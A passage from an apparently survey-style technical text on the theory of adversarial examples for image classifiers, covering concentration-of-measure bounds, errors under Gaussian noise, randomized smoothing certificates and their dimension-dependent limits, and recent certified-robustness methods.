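$$D(E) \le O\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{d}}\right).$$

Here $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most $t$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. Among error sets of a given area, a cap around a pole has the largest mean distance from a random point. The height of a random point is close to normal with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$, so a cap with area $1-p$ starts at a height of about $\Phi^{-1}(p)/\sqrt{d}$. Nearly all points are close to the equator, so they are about that far from the cap. For an error rate of 1% and $d = 500$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is 2.33 and $\sqrt{500}$ is 22.4, so the mean distance is at most about 0.10.

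The same formula gives these approximate limits for other error rates and dimensions, on a sphere of radius 1:

| Error rate | $d = 500$ | $d = 3{,}072$ | $d = 150{,}528$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 | 0.042 | 0.006 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.17 | 0.067 | 0.010 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.23 | 0.094 | 0.013 |
| 1 in $10^{20}$ | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.024 |

Lowering the error rate can move the errors only slightly farther from a typical input. A model with an error rate of 1 in 10 million makes 100,000 times fewer errors than one with an error rate of 1%, but its errors can be only a little over twice as far away.

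Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks to see how close real ones come to this limit. They used three designs, ranging from one hidden layer to eight layers with 29 million parameters, and training sets from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply. Whenever a network made enough errors to measure its error rate, the mean distance was close to the largest possible for that rate, so the error rate alone nearly determines the distance for these networks. The comparison is less certain for the network with no observed errors. Its true error rate on the inner sphere is probably below 3 in 10 million, and a cap of that size would allow a mean distance of 0.22, compared with the 0.18 that the attack found. If the true rate is much lower, the limit is higher and the network falls further short of it.

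In the trained networks, the mean distance fell from about 0.7 in 100 dimensions to 0.18 in 500, nearly a fourfold drop, whereas the theorem's factor of $1/\sqrt{d}$ accounts for only a 2.2-fold drop. The 500-dimensional network probably also had a higher error rate. The attack found no errors in fewer than 100 dimensions, though some may have existed.

Almost all misclassified points are also close to correctly classified ones. In 500 dimensions, if the correctly classified points cover at least half of the sphere, at most 3 points in 100,000 are farther than 0.2 from the nearest correctly classified point. If the error rate is 1%, that is at most 0.3% of the errors. Gilmer and colleagues infer that adversarial examples on the spheres have no distinguishing feature that could be used to detect them, because almost any error is a small change away from some correctly classified point.

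### A network that is wrong in most directions and right on average

One of the three designs shows how a network can have an extremely low error rate and still have errors near every point. This quadratic network has a single hidden layer whose units square their inputs. After a suitable rotation of the axes, its score is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500} a_i z_i^2 - 1,$$

where the $z_i$ are the rotated coordinates of the input and the $a_i$ are coefficients that depend on the learned parameters. A positive score means the outer sphere. A point on the inner sphere that lies exactly on axis $i$ gets a score of $a_i - 1$, so $a_i$ must not exceed 1. The matching point on the outer sphere gets $1.69a_i - 1$, so $a_i$ must be at least $1/1.69$, or about 0.59. The network is right everywhere if and only if all 500 coefficients lie between these limits.

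Gilmer and colleagues trained this network on a million points. It made no errors on 20 million test points, even though 325 of its 500 coefficients were outside the limits, and they estimate its error rate at $10^{-20}$. Those figures come from the paper's main text, but a histogram caption gives 394 such coefficients and an error rate of $10^{-11}$, possibly for another training run.

The network still classifies almost every point correctly because the squares of a typical point's coordinates are spread over all 500 axes, so the point's score depends on the average coefficient. Suppose that half of the coefficients are 0.5 and half are 1.1. All of them are wrong, but their average is 0.8, which is well within the limits, and the error rate is below $10^{-18}$. An attacker can shrink the coordinates whose coefficients are 0.5 and enlarge the others until the score of an inner point rises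 above zero. For a typical point, this takes a change of length 0.36.

The quadratic network, trained on 50 million fresh points, learned 500 correct coefficients and had no adversarial examples. The ReLU network still had errors after training on the same amount of data, so both the data and the design of the model mattered. More training doesn't always help. When Gilmer and colleagues started the quadratic network from a perfect set of coefficients and trained it on the limited data, the average loss kept falling but the worst-case loss rose, and after 1,000 steps the attack could find errors again. Higher confidence on typical points lowers the training loss, and training can raise that confidence by pushing some coefficients past their limits.

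### From the sphere to other distributions

The two-step argument of Mahloujifar and colleagues uses only the concentration function, so it works for any distribution and any measure of distance for which somebody has bounded that function. They apply it to normal Lévy families, which are sequences of distributions, one for each dimension, that satisfy

$$\alpha_d(\varepsilon) \le k_1 e^{-k_2\varepsilon^2 d}$$

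for some constants $k_1$ and $k_2$. If a classifier has error rate $\mu(E)$ on such a distribution, then a budget just above

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(k_1/\mu(E))}{k_2 d}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(k_1/\gamma)}{k_2 d}}$$

reaches an error from all but a fraction γ of the inputs. The first root alone is enough for half of them. These constants are worse than the ones Gilmer and colleagues get for the sphere, where mathematicians know which shape expands least. In exchange, the theorem covers many cases in which nobody knows the best shape.

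Mahloujifar and colleagues list uniform distributions on the sphere, the ball and the cube, the multidimensional Gaussian distribution, random rotations, random permutations, and every product distribution. In a product distribution, each coordinate is drawn independently of the others, and distance here is the Hamming distance, the number of coordinates that differ. If the error rate is 1%, an attacker who changes $\sqrt{9.21\,d}$ coordinates can reach an error from at least 99% of inputs. This comes to 31 coordinates out of 100, 304 out of 10,000, or 3,035 out of a million. With 100 coordinates, the attacker changes almost a third of the input, which is hardly a small change, but with a million the share is only 0.3%. The pixels of a photograph are far from independent, so this result doesn't cover images.

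The example also shows that whether a change is "small" depends on the unit of distance. The number of changed coordinates grows in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$, but the fraction of the input that changes shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$. Mahloujifar and colleagues note that the definition of a Lévy family usually scales distances so that typical points are about 1 apart. On that scale, the budget shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$.

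Concentration also applies to the training data. A training set of $n$ independent examples is a single point drawn from a product distribution, with one coordinate per example. Suppose a deterministic learning procedure produces a bad model from 1% of training sets. By the same argument, an attacker who sees the whole training set can produce a bad model 99% of the time by replacing at most $\sqrt{9.21\,n}$ examples with other, correctly labelled ones. For $n = 50{,}000$, that is about 680 examples, or 1.4%. The proof shows that such replacements exist but gives no practical way to find them.

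### Errors in noise and the distance to the boundary

Nobody can write down the distribution of natural images. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, get around this by adding noise with a known distribution. They start with an image that the network classifies correctly and add Gaussian noise to it, with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. If the errors fill a half-space, meaning everything on the far side of a flat boundary, then noise causes an error only when its component towards the boundary is large enough. That component is a normal variable with standard deviation σ in any number of dimensions. An error rate of $\mu$ in the noise therefore puts the boundary at a distance of exactly

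$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu).$$

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away. The dimension affects only the length of the noise, which is about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. In three dimensions that is 0.17, so typical noise is too short to reach the nearest error. For a CIFAR-10 image it is 5.5, and for a photograph with $d = 150{,}528$ it is about 39, roughly 170 times the distance to the nearest error. The nearest error is therefore very close to the clean image, even though much larger random noise causes an error only 1% of the time.

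Ford and colleagues tested this formula on three CIFAR-10 networks, one trained normally, one on noisy images and one adversarially, and on two ImageNet networks, one trained normally and one on noisy images. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies, and used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error within a distance of 1. For most images, the distance to the error they found was close to the formula's prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated the most, with errors farther away than predicted. The overall agreement fits Fawzi and colleagues' earlier finding that boundaries look nearly flat close to an image.

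The formula is less reliable for single images. When noise with σ = 0.08 was added to a photograph of a panda, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". From that rate, the formula predicts an error with that label at a distance of 0.25, and an attack aimed at the label found one at 0.19. But an attack that allowed any wrong label found an error at 0.024, where the network's label was "indri", a kind of lemur. A half-space that close would contain 38% of the noisy copies. Unless noise produced the label "indri" about that often, the half-space model is very inaccurate for this error.

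For noisy images, unlike clean ones, the error rate limits the distance to the nearest error even if the boundary isn't flat. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, when sets with the same probability under Gaussian noise are extended by the same distance in every direction, none grows less than a half-space. So if a model has an error rate of $\mu$ in the noise, at least half of the noisy copies lie within $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$ of an error. Ford and colleagues took 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and searched for the nearest error to each. For all five networks, the median distance was close to this limit. To raise it above 0.5 at σ = 0.1, a network would have to make fewer than 3 errors in 10 million noisy copies. Real networks make far more. One CIFAR-10 network trained on noise with σ = 0.15 had 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images.

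This theorem guarantees nothing about the clean image, because the centre of a high-dimensional Gaussian distribution is not a typical point. For example, a classifier could label everything within 5.7 of a CIFAR-10 image correctly and everything beyond that wrongly. At σ = 0.1, it would misclassify about 1% of noisy copies, and a typical noisy copy would lie within 0.2 of an error. Yet the clean image would be 5.7 away from one, about 25 times as far as the half-space formula predicts. So the theorem allows a network to make errors in noise and still be robust on clean images. The evidence that ordinary networks are not like this comes from the measurements.

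An adversarially trained MNIST network is a partial exception. It resists small changes to every pixel, but its accuracy under Gaussian noise at σ = 0.3 is 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. According to Ford and colleagues, the adversarially trained network seems to have learned to threshold the pixels, turning each one into ink or no ink. This removes small changes and makes the network's response far from linear.

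Testing with noise is still a useful way to check claims of robustness. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences, including JPEG compression and random resizing, that had seemed to work because they hid the gradient from the attacker. None improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. Networks trained on noisy images became moderately more robust to attack, which is evidence that at least some of the increase in attack length that Sutton and colleagues saw was real.

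The paper's title suggests that errors in noise explain adversarial examples, which seems to go too far. If the boundary is flat, the error rate in noise and the distance to the nearest error both measure how close the boundary is. The formula uses the error rate to predict the distance, but it doesn't explain why training leaves the boundary so close to the images.

### Where the argument can fail

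The theorems about error sets apply only to classifiers that make some errors, so they don't cover the quadratic network with correct coefficients, which makes none. A very low error rate isn't enough to keep errors far from most inputs, because the rate has to fall exponentially with the dimension. To keep the mean distance to the nearest error at 0.1 on a sphere of radius 1, the error rate can be about 1 in 80 in 500 dimensions, but it must be about 1 in 70 million in 3,072 dimensions and below $10^{-328}$ in 150,528. No test could confirm a rate that low. Shafahi and colleagues don't require the classifier to make errors, because they define failure in a way that allows even a perfect classifier to have adversarial examples.

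The distribution also has to be concentrated, and a high dimension doesn't ensure this. The two-sphere data as a whole are not concentrated at short distances, because the inner sphere holds half of the probability and enlarging it by less than 0.3 adds none of the outer sphere. A classifier that mislabelled the entire outer sphere and nothing else would have an error rate of 50%, but no errors less than 0.3 from any inner point. The theorem of Gilmer and colleagues avoids this problem by treating one sphere at a time. Similarly, any dataset with well-separated classes can be concentrated only within each class, so we can't infer from errors in one class whether inputs in another lie close to an error.

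In a real dataset such as MNIST, a small error set can lie far from a typical input. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error set from the 1% of digits farthest out along the direction in which the digits vary most. The mean distance to this set is 6.59, compared with 1.3 for the errors of an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%. So no theorem based on the error rate alone can guarantee that the mean distance to a 1% error set is below 6.59. They also cut off 0.01% of the digits along a direction in which the digits hardly vary, and the mean distance to that set was only 0.084. On the sphere, the data vary equally in all directions, so the choice of direction makes no difference.

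Adversarial training has already achieved some of that possible improvement. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues had an error rate of 1.4%, about twice that of the ordinary network, but the estimated mean distance from an input to the nearest error was 5.0, nearly four times as far. The true distance is probably somewhat smaller. Still, on MNIST a network can become much more robust without becoming more accurate, whereas the networks on the spheres were already close to the limit. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also doubt that classes of larger images are spread out as the theorems assume.

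Even on a concentrated distribution, the guaranteed distance to an error may not be small compared with the budgets that researchers use. Suppose that images had independent Gaussian pixel values with a standard deviation of 0.25. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a network with an error rate of 5% would have an error within 0.41 of at least half of all images, whatever their dimension. For larger images, 0.41 is a smaller fraction of the typical distance between two images, but it is the same fraction of a fixed budget. The usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, only slightly more than 0.41. If the network's error rate were below 2.3%, the inequality would allow a median distance to the nearest error of more than 0.5.

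## How averaging over noise gives a guarantee in every direction

A network can be right on 99% of the noisy copies of an image and still misclassify an image very close to the original. If we instead classify the image by a majority vote over its noisy copies, no change shorter than a known length can alter the result, whatever its direction. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the best possible value for that length, after two other groups had proved smaller ones.

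### The vote and its certificate

Take any classifier $f$, choose a noise level σ, and define a new classifier

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; \Pr\big[f(x+\eta) = c\big], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

The smoothed classifier $g$ returns whichever class the base classifier $f$ gives most often to noisy copies of $x$. The name for this method is randomized smoothing. Suppose that $f$ gives class A to a share of at least $p_A$ of the noisy copies, with $p_A$ above one half. Then $g$ returns A at every point whose ℓ2 distance from $x$ is less than

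$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

To prove this, let an attacker move $x$ by δ, which moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Class A keeps its majority as long as its share of the moved cloud stays above one half. We don't know which parts of the cloud $f$ labels A, so we have to assume the arrangement that loses the most probability when the cloud moves. The move changes the probability density at a point $x + z$ by the factor

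$$\exp\!\left(\frac{z\cdot\delta}{\sigma^2} - \frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which depends only on how far $z$ extends in the direction of δ. The worst region for class A therefore consists of the points that lie farthest back, against the direction of δ. This is a half-space with a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. To hold a share $p_A$ of the original cloud, its boundary must lie $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ ahead of $x$. The share of class A falls to one half only when the centre of the cloud reaches that boundary, so no shorter move can change the vote.

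The half-space also shows that this radius is the largest we can guarantee without knowing more about $f$. For any longer δ, there is a base classifier with the same vote shares whose vote changes. When $f$ is linear, smoothing leaves it unchanged, and the certified radius is the exact distance to the boundary.

Ford and colleagues' formula for the distance to the nearest error, $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$, is the same expression with $\mu = 1 - p_A$. Their estimate was exact only for a flat boundary, but the expression is a lower bound for the smoothed classifier whatever the shape of its boundary. The bound does not apply to the original network, which can still have an error much closer to the image, but a small region of errors has little effect on the smoothed classifier's vote if few noisy copies land in it.

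We can also derive the certificate from a Lipschitz constant. As Cohen and colleagues note, later papers proved that $\Phi^{-1}$ of a class's vote share changes by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of change in the input. Dividing $\Phi^{-1}$ of the vote share by this Lipschitz constant gives the certified radius. Averaging over noise provides a useful Lipschitz bound even for a network like AlexNet, whose layer-by-layer bound is far too large to guarantee anything.

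### An example with a photograph

Let $d = 150{,}528$, $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p_A = 0.99$. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.99) \approx 2.33$, the certified $\ell_2$ radius is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A) \approx 0.58$. The network has to classify the image correctly under noise with a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt{d} \approx 0.25 \times 388 = 97$, which is about 170 times the radius.

Since an ℓ∞ change of ε can have an ℓ2 length of up to $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$, the certificate covers ℓ∞ changes only up to $0.58/388 = 0.0015$, or about 0.4/255. Researchers commonly test ImageNet models at 4/255, about ten times as much. Certifying 4/255 this way would require an ℓ2 radius of 6.1, and therefore noise with σ = 2.6 at the same vote share. Pixel values run only from 0 to 1, so that much noise would hide most of the photograph.

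### Counting the votes

Nobody can compute the vote shares of a neural network exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to find a lower confidence bound on its share, $p_A$, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the bound on $p_A$ is only about 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. With σ = 0.25, the certified radius therefore cannot exceed 0.95 for any image, however robust the classifier is. Using ten times as many copies would raise the limit only to about 4.35σ.

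The base network also needs training on noisy images, because an ordinary network has never seen anything like them and may give the right class too few votes. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 as the base network, Cohen and colleagues got these results on 500 test images, using the best noise level for each ℓ2 radius:

| ℓ2 radius | Correct on unaltered images | Correct and certified at this radius | Noise level σ |
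|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

Certifying a larger radius requires more noise, which lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Certification is also slow, taking 110 seconds per ImageNet image on one graphics processor. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time to certify all 50,000 ImageNet validation images at more than 1,500 processor-hours and proposes estimating the radius with a trained model instead. Classifying an image without certifying it requires far fewer noisy copies. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the procedure gave no answer for 12% of images because the vote was too close.

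### Why other kinds of noise don't help with ℓ∞

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise distributions might give similar guarantees in other norms. In 2020, three groups showed that for ℓ∞, a certificate that uses only the vote shares loses a factor of $\sqrt{d}$ whatever the noise distribution.

Two base classifiers show where the loss comes from. One uses a single pixel and the other uses the average of all pixels, and both have a flat boundary at an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 from the image. Under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25, both classify 97.7% of noisy copies correctly. An ℓ∞ attacker has to change the single pixel by 0.5 to fool the first classifier, but can fool the second by changing every pixel by $0.5/\sqrt{d}$, or about 0.33/255 for the photograph. Because the vote share is the same for both, someone who knows only that share can't certify an ℓ∞ radius above 0.33/255 for either.

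Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, used a classifier that adds up all the pixels to prove this for any symmetric, continuous noise that is independent and identically distributed across coordinates. The sum of $d$ noise values has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, while an attacker who adds ε to every pixel moves the sum by $\varepsilon d$. A change of about $\sigma/\sqrt{d}$ per pixel is therefore enough. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the vote shares of the top two classes, the largest ℓ∞ radius that anyone can certify is at most

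$$\frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{d}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-p_A}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{p_B}}\right).$$

For the photograph, with σ = 0.25 and shares of 99% and 1%, this comes to about 1.2/255. So the best noise of this kind might triple the Gaussian radius of 0.4/255, but it couldn't reach 4/255. Kumar and colleagues also proved that for the norms between ℓ2 and ℓ∞, the ℓq norms $(\sum_i |\delta_i|^q)^{1/q}$ with $q$ above 2, the radius shrinks in proportion to $d^{1/q - 1/2}$. With uniform noise in a cube, the ℓ∞ radius shrinks much faster, in proportion to $1/d$.

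Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, allow any noise distribution, whether or not its coordinates are independent. For smoothing to protect every possible base classifier, shifting the noise by any change within the budget must leave its distribution nearly the same, so the noise must be at least about as wide as the change in that direction. An ℓ∞ budget of ε contains at least $d/2$ mutually perpendicular changes, each of length at least $\varepsilon\sqrt{d/2}$. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of the noise must then be of order $\varepsilon^2 d^2$. The average variance per coordinate must therefore grow in proportion to $d$, and Blum and colleagues prove that the variance grows this way in 99% of the coordinates.

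But their constants are loose. For the photograph, with a budget of 4/255 and vote shares of 75% and 25%, the proven minimum standard deviation of the noise is about 0.3 per coordinate, and a network can still classify images with that much noise. Gaussian noise would need a standard deviation of about 9. The theorem shows how the required noise grows with the dimension, but it doesn't rule out a guarantee at 4/255 on ImageNet.

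*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) proves the most general of the three results, which lets the noise distribution vary from one input to the next. The result requires that nearby inputs have similar noise distributions, so that the vote is stable, and that some base classifier can still tell apart any two inputs at a distance of 1 or more after smoothing. Under these conditions, the certified radius is at most of order $1/\sqrt{d}$ in ℓ∞. In ℓ2 and in ℓ1, which adds up the absolute changes, it can stay constant but can't grow with $d$. Gaussian noise achieves the best possible dependence on $d$ in all three norms.

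For Gaussian noise, the bound on the certified ℓ2 radius in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) is about 5σ in any dimension. The paper concludes that the ℓ2 radius, too, shrinks as $d$ grows, because the bound has a factor of $1/\sqrt{d}$. But that factor multiplies the radius of a ball that contains most of the noise, which is about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, so the dependence on $d$ cancels.

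### A limit of the method

The single-pixel classifier is robust to any ℓ∞ change below 0.5, however many other pixels the image has. Smoothing certifies only $0.5/\sqrt{d}$ for it, so the certificate understates its robustness. None of the three results rules out robust classifiers in high dimensions.

For ℓ∞, the second condition is stronger than Yang and colleagues suggest when they call it very mild. Two images that differ by 1 in a single pixel are at an ℓ∞ distance of 1, so the condition requires that they remain distinguishable under the noise, though an image classifier seldom needs to distinguish them. Two images that differ in most of their pixels remain distinguishable even if σ grows in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$, and in that case the certified ℓ∞ radius doesn't shrink as d increases.

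The more an image's pixels repeat one another, the more noise it can tolerate. Cohen and colleagues note that a picture remains recognisable under more noise at 224 × 224 pixels than at 56 × 56. Averaging blocks of 4 × 4 pixels reduces the noise fourfold, so the larger version can tolerate four times as much. That gives four times the ℓ2 radius and the same ℓ∞ radius. Blum and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 48 and 64 pixels a side, raised σ from 0.12 to 0.18 and 0.24 to match, and got similar curves of certified accuracy for all three sizes. This supports the $\sigma/\sqrt{d}$ rule, as they concluded, but it also shows that extra pixels are harmless when they add no new detail.

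To get around the limit, Blum and colleagues suggest reducing the dimension of the images before adding noise. Yang and colleagues suggest collecting more information about the base classifier than its vote shares, though one existing method that does this is 100 times slower. A survey, *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023), points to double sampling randomized smoothing.

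### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Recent progress in ℓ2 has come largely from better recognition of noisy images. In denoised smoothing, a separate model removes the noise from each copy before an ordinary classifier labels it. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, do this very well. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) describes such a system for ImageNet, with a classifier that is 88.6% accurate on ordinary validation images. Removing the noise in many small steps instead of one lowered accuracy on clean images, because each step adds randomness and so increases the variance.

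The noise level that gives the largest radius varies a lot from image to image, so using one level for all images makes some radii smaller than they could be. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) choose the level separately for each input. An attacker might then change the level by changing the image, but they prove that the certificate remains valid within any region around the image where the level is constant. A second smoothed model chooses the level and certifies that it doesn't change nearby. On CIFAR-10, they report relative gains in certified accuracy of 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% over earlier methods of this kind, at ℓ2 radii of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. On ImageNet, the gains are 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. The second model adds about 60% to the computation at inference.

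MNIST is much easier. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports that, with σ = 0.25, plain smoothing certifies 69.0% of digits at an ℓ2 radius of 0.75, a pretrained diffusion denoiser certifies 90.2%, and a specialised training method called SmoothMix certifies 96.9%. None of the three certifies any digits at a radius of 1.0. That radius is 4σ, and certifying it with a 0.1% chance of failure would take more than 200,000 noisy copies that all get the same label.

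Certified accuracy in ℓ∞ is far below the accuracy networks achieve against actual attacks. Blum and colleagues certified 62.6% of CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255, with 78.8% accuracy on unaltered images. This was the best result they knew of in 2020 without extra data. A change of 2/255 in ℓ∞ corresponds to an ℓ2 radius of 0.435. If they certified at the noise level they trained with, 0.12, the network had to label more than 99.98% of an image's noisy copies correctly to certify the image. The best network in Bunzel's comparison withstands attacks at four times the 2/255 budget on about three quarters of images, but without a guarantee.

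Other recent work tries to reduce the computation that certificates require. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation based on a locally linear approximation of the network. It reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and certification nearly ten times as fast. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes substitute certificates that require less computation and give a marginal guarantee, which holds on average over inputs rather than for each input separately.

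Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) use no noise in *LipNeXt*. They build the network from layers that can't increase the distance between two inputs, so the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is 1. The matrices in these layers are orthogonal, so they rotate or reflect their inputs without stretching them. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution applied to one channel preserves all distances only if it just shifts the image, with or without a change of sign, so they don't use ordinary convolutions. The certificate requires no sampling and has no chance of failure. On ImageNet, networks with one to two billion parameters improved certified accuracy by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz-based models at an ℓ2 radius of 1. For a photograph with 150,528 values, dividing that radius by $\sqrt{d}$ gives an ℓ∞ guarantee of less than 0.7/255.

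## Theorems that apply to every classifier, even a perfect one

The theorems about error sets don't apply to a classifier that makes no errors, but Shafahi and colleagues proved results that also cover this case. They use the corrupted-instance definition of failure, which counts an input of class $c$ as vulnerable if some input within ε of it gets any label other than $c$. Their proofs expand the set of inputs that the classifier assigns to other classes, and this set is large even if every label is right.

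### The sphere theorem

Let the inputs lie on a sphere of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions, and let the classifier label every point on it. Let $c$ be a class that covers at most half of the surface. This condition excludes at most one class, because two classes can't both cover more than half.

1. The points that the classifier assigns to other classes cover at least half of the sphere.
2. By the isoperimetric inequality, these points and everything within ε of them, measured along the surface, cover all but at most $\sqrt{\pi/8}\,e^{-(d-1)\varepsilon^2/2}$ of the sphere.
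3. The remaining points are the safe set. The classifier labels each of them $c$, along with everything within ε of it. Any input of class $c$ outside the safe set is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example.
4. The inputs of class $c$ may be denser in some places than in others. Let $V$ be their peak density, as a multiple of the density of a uniform distribution. A set that covers a given share of the sphere can hold at most $V$ times that share of the class, so the safe share of the class is at most

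$$V\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}}\;e^{-(d-1)\varepsilon^2/2}.$$

For $d = 3{,}072$, ε = 0.1 and a uniform density ($V = 1$), this is about 1.3 in 10 million. However, a class with $V = 1$ covers the whole sphere evenly, so it must overlap with every other class. If ten classes divide the sphere equally, each has $V = 10$, which gives 1.3 in a million.

The bound is uninformative once $V$ reaches about 7.4 million, which can happen even for a class that isn't small in any ordinary sense. Suppose a class fills the cap of points at least 0.1 above the equator. This cap is nearly a hemisphere in three dimensions, but in 3,072 dimensions it holds only about 1 in 70 million of the surface, so $V$ is about 70 million. If a classifier assigns the whole northern half to this class, no change of up to 0.1 to any input in the class will alter its label.

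### Images in a cube

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so images lie in a cube rather than on a sphere. Nobody knows which shapes expand least in a cube, so Shafahi and colleagues borrow the answer for Gaussian distributions, where it is a half-space. They take a vector of independent standard normal values and replace each value $t$ by $\Phi(t)$, which spreads the vectors evenly over the cube. The slope of Φ is at most $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, so this step shrinks every distance by a factor of at least 2.5. An expansion by ε in the cube therefore covers at least as much as an expansion by $\sqrt{2\pi}\,\varepsilon$ does in the Gaussian space. If $U$ is the peak density of the class, its safe share is at most

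$$U\big(1-\Phi(\sqrt{2\pi}\,\varepsilon)\big) \;\le\; U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

The published theorem has $-2\pi\varepsilon^2$ in the exponent, an error that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues correct. The error comes from the last step of the proof, which writes the Gaussian tail with $e^{-t^2}$ instead of $e^{-t^2/2}$. With $U = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 2$, the correct formula gives a safe share of about 3 in 10 million, while the published one gives about 1 in a trillion. The cube's diameter is $\sqrt{3072}$, or about 55, so a change of length 2 is fairly small.

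The dimension doesn't appear in this formula, so a fixed ℓ2 budget is equally powerful for images of any size. But the change is less visible in a larger image. A change of length 2, spread evenly over every coordinate, shifts each one by about nine brightness levels in a CIFAR-10 image and just over one in a 224 × 224 photograph. Even at the usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10, ε = 0.5, at most about 10% of the class is safe when $U = 1$.

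At ε = 2, the bound gives no guarantee if a class's peak density is 3.6 million or more. A class reaches that density if it is spread evenly over the part of the cube where no value exceeds 0.995, which excludes only the top one or two of the 256 brightness levels. If the limit is 0.9 instead, the bound gives no guarantee until ε reaches about 10. If the limit is 0.5, it gives none until ε reaches about 26, which is more than the typical distance between two random points in the cube.

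Images can still be vulnerable when the bound is empty. If the classifier assigns at most half of the smaller cube to the class, we can stretch that cube back to full size and apply the theorem again with $U = 1$. So a high peak density could mean that the class is well protected, or only that the full cube was the wrong space for measuring density.

Shafahi and colleagues also prove a weaker theorem, which guarantees only that some input of the class has an adversarial example within ε. It requires the inputs of the class to occupy a volume of at least $\tfrac12 e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}$. At ε = 10 and $d = 3{,}072$, a box with sides about 0.9 long has that volume. This condition is much easier to meet, but it is unsurprising that a class contains at least one vulnerable image.

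### Changes to every pixel and changes to a few

An ℓ2 change of length ε alters no coordinate by more than ε, so the cube theorem also holds for ℓ∞. But it guarantees very little at the ℓ∞ distances of interest, which are far below 1 because changing each coordinate by up to 1 can turn any image into any other. If a set fills half of the cube, the theorem guarantees only that the points within ℓ∞ distance 8/255 of the set fill at least 53% of the cube.

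A better proof wouldn't help, because a classifier may check only whether the first coordinate is above 0.5. Expanding either half by 8/255 then increases its share from 50% to only 53%. Classifiers that average all the coordinates are far more fragile under ℓ∞ changes, but a theorem about every classifier must also hold for the one that checks a single coordinate.

The guarantee is stronger with more classes, because each class then has a smaller region and a larger share of its points is near the edge. If 1,000 classes divide the cube equally, as ImageNet's classes might, the theorem guarantees that about 12% of a class is vulnerable at 4/255.

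Shafahi and colleagues remark that the ℓ∞ guarantees are much stronger on the sphere. The difference seems to be mostly due to units. On a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, a typical coordinate is about 0.018 in magnitude, so an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 is more than five times that size.

For sparse attacks, which may change at most $s$ coordinates but by any amount, the safe share is at most

$$2U e^{-s^2/d}.$$

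With $U = 1$, an attacker can succeed on 99% of the images in a class by changing 128 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, or 894 of the 150,528 in a larger photograph. The share of values that has to change falls from 4.2% to 0.6%. For a CIFAR-10 image, the theorem guarantees nothing about attacks that change 46 values or fewer, so it doesn't cover the one- and two-pixel attacks that have fooled real networks.

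### Images from a smooth generator

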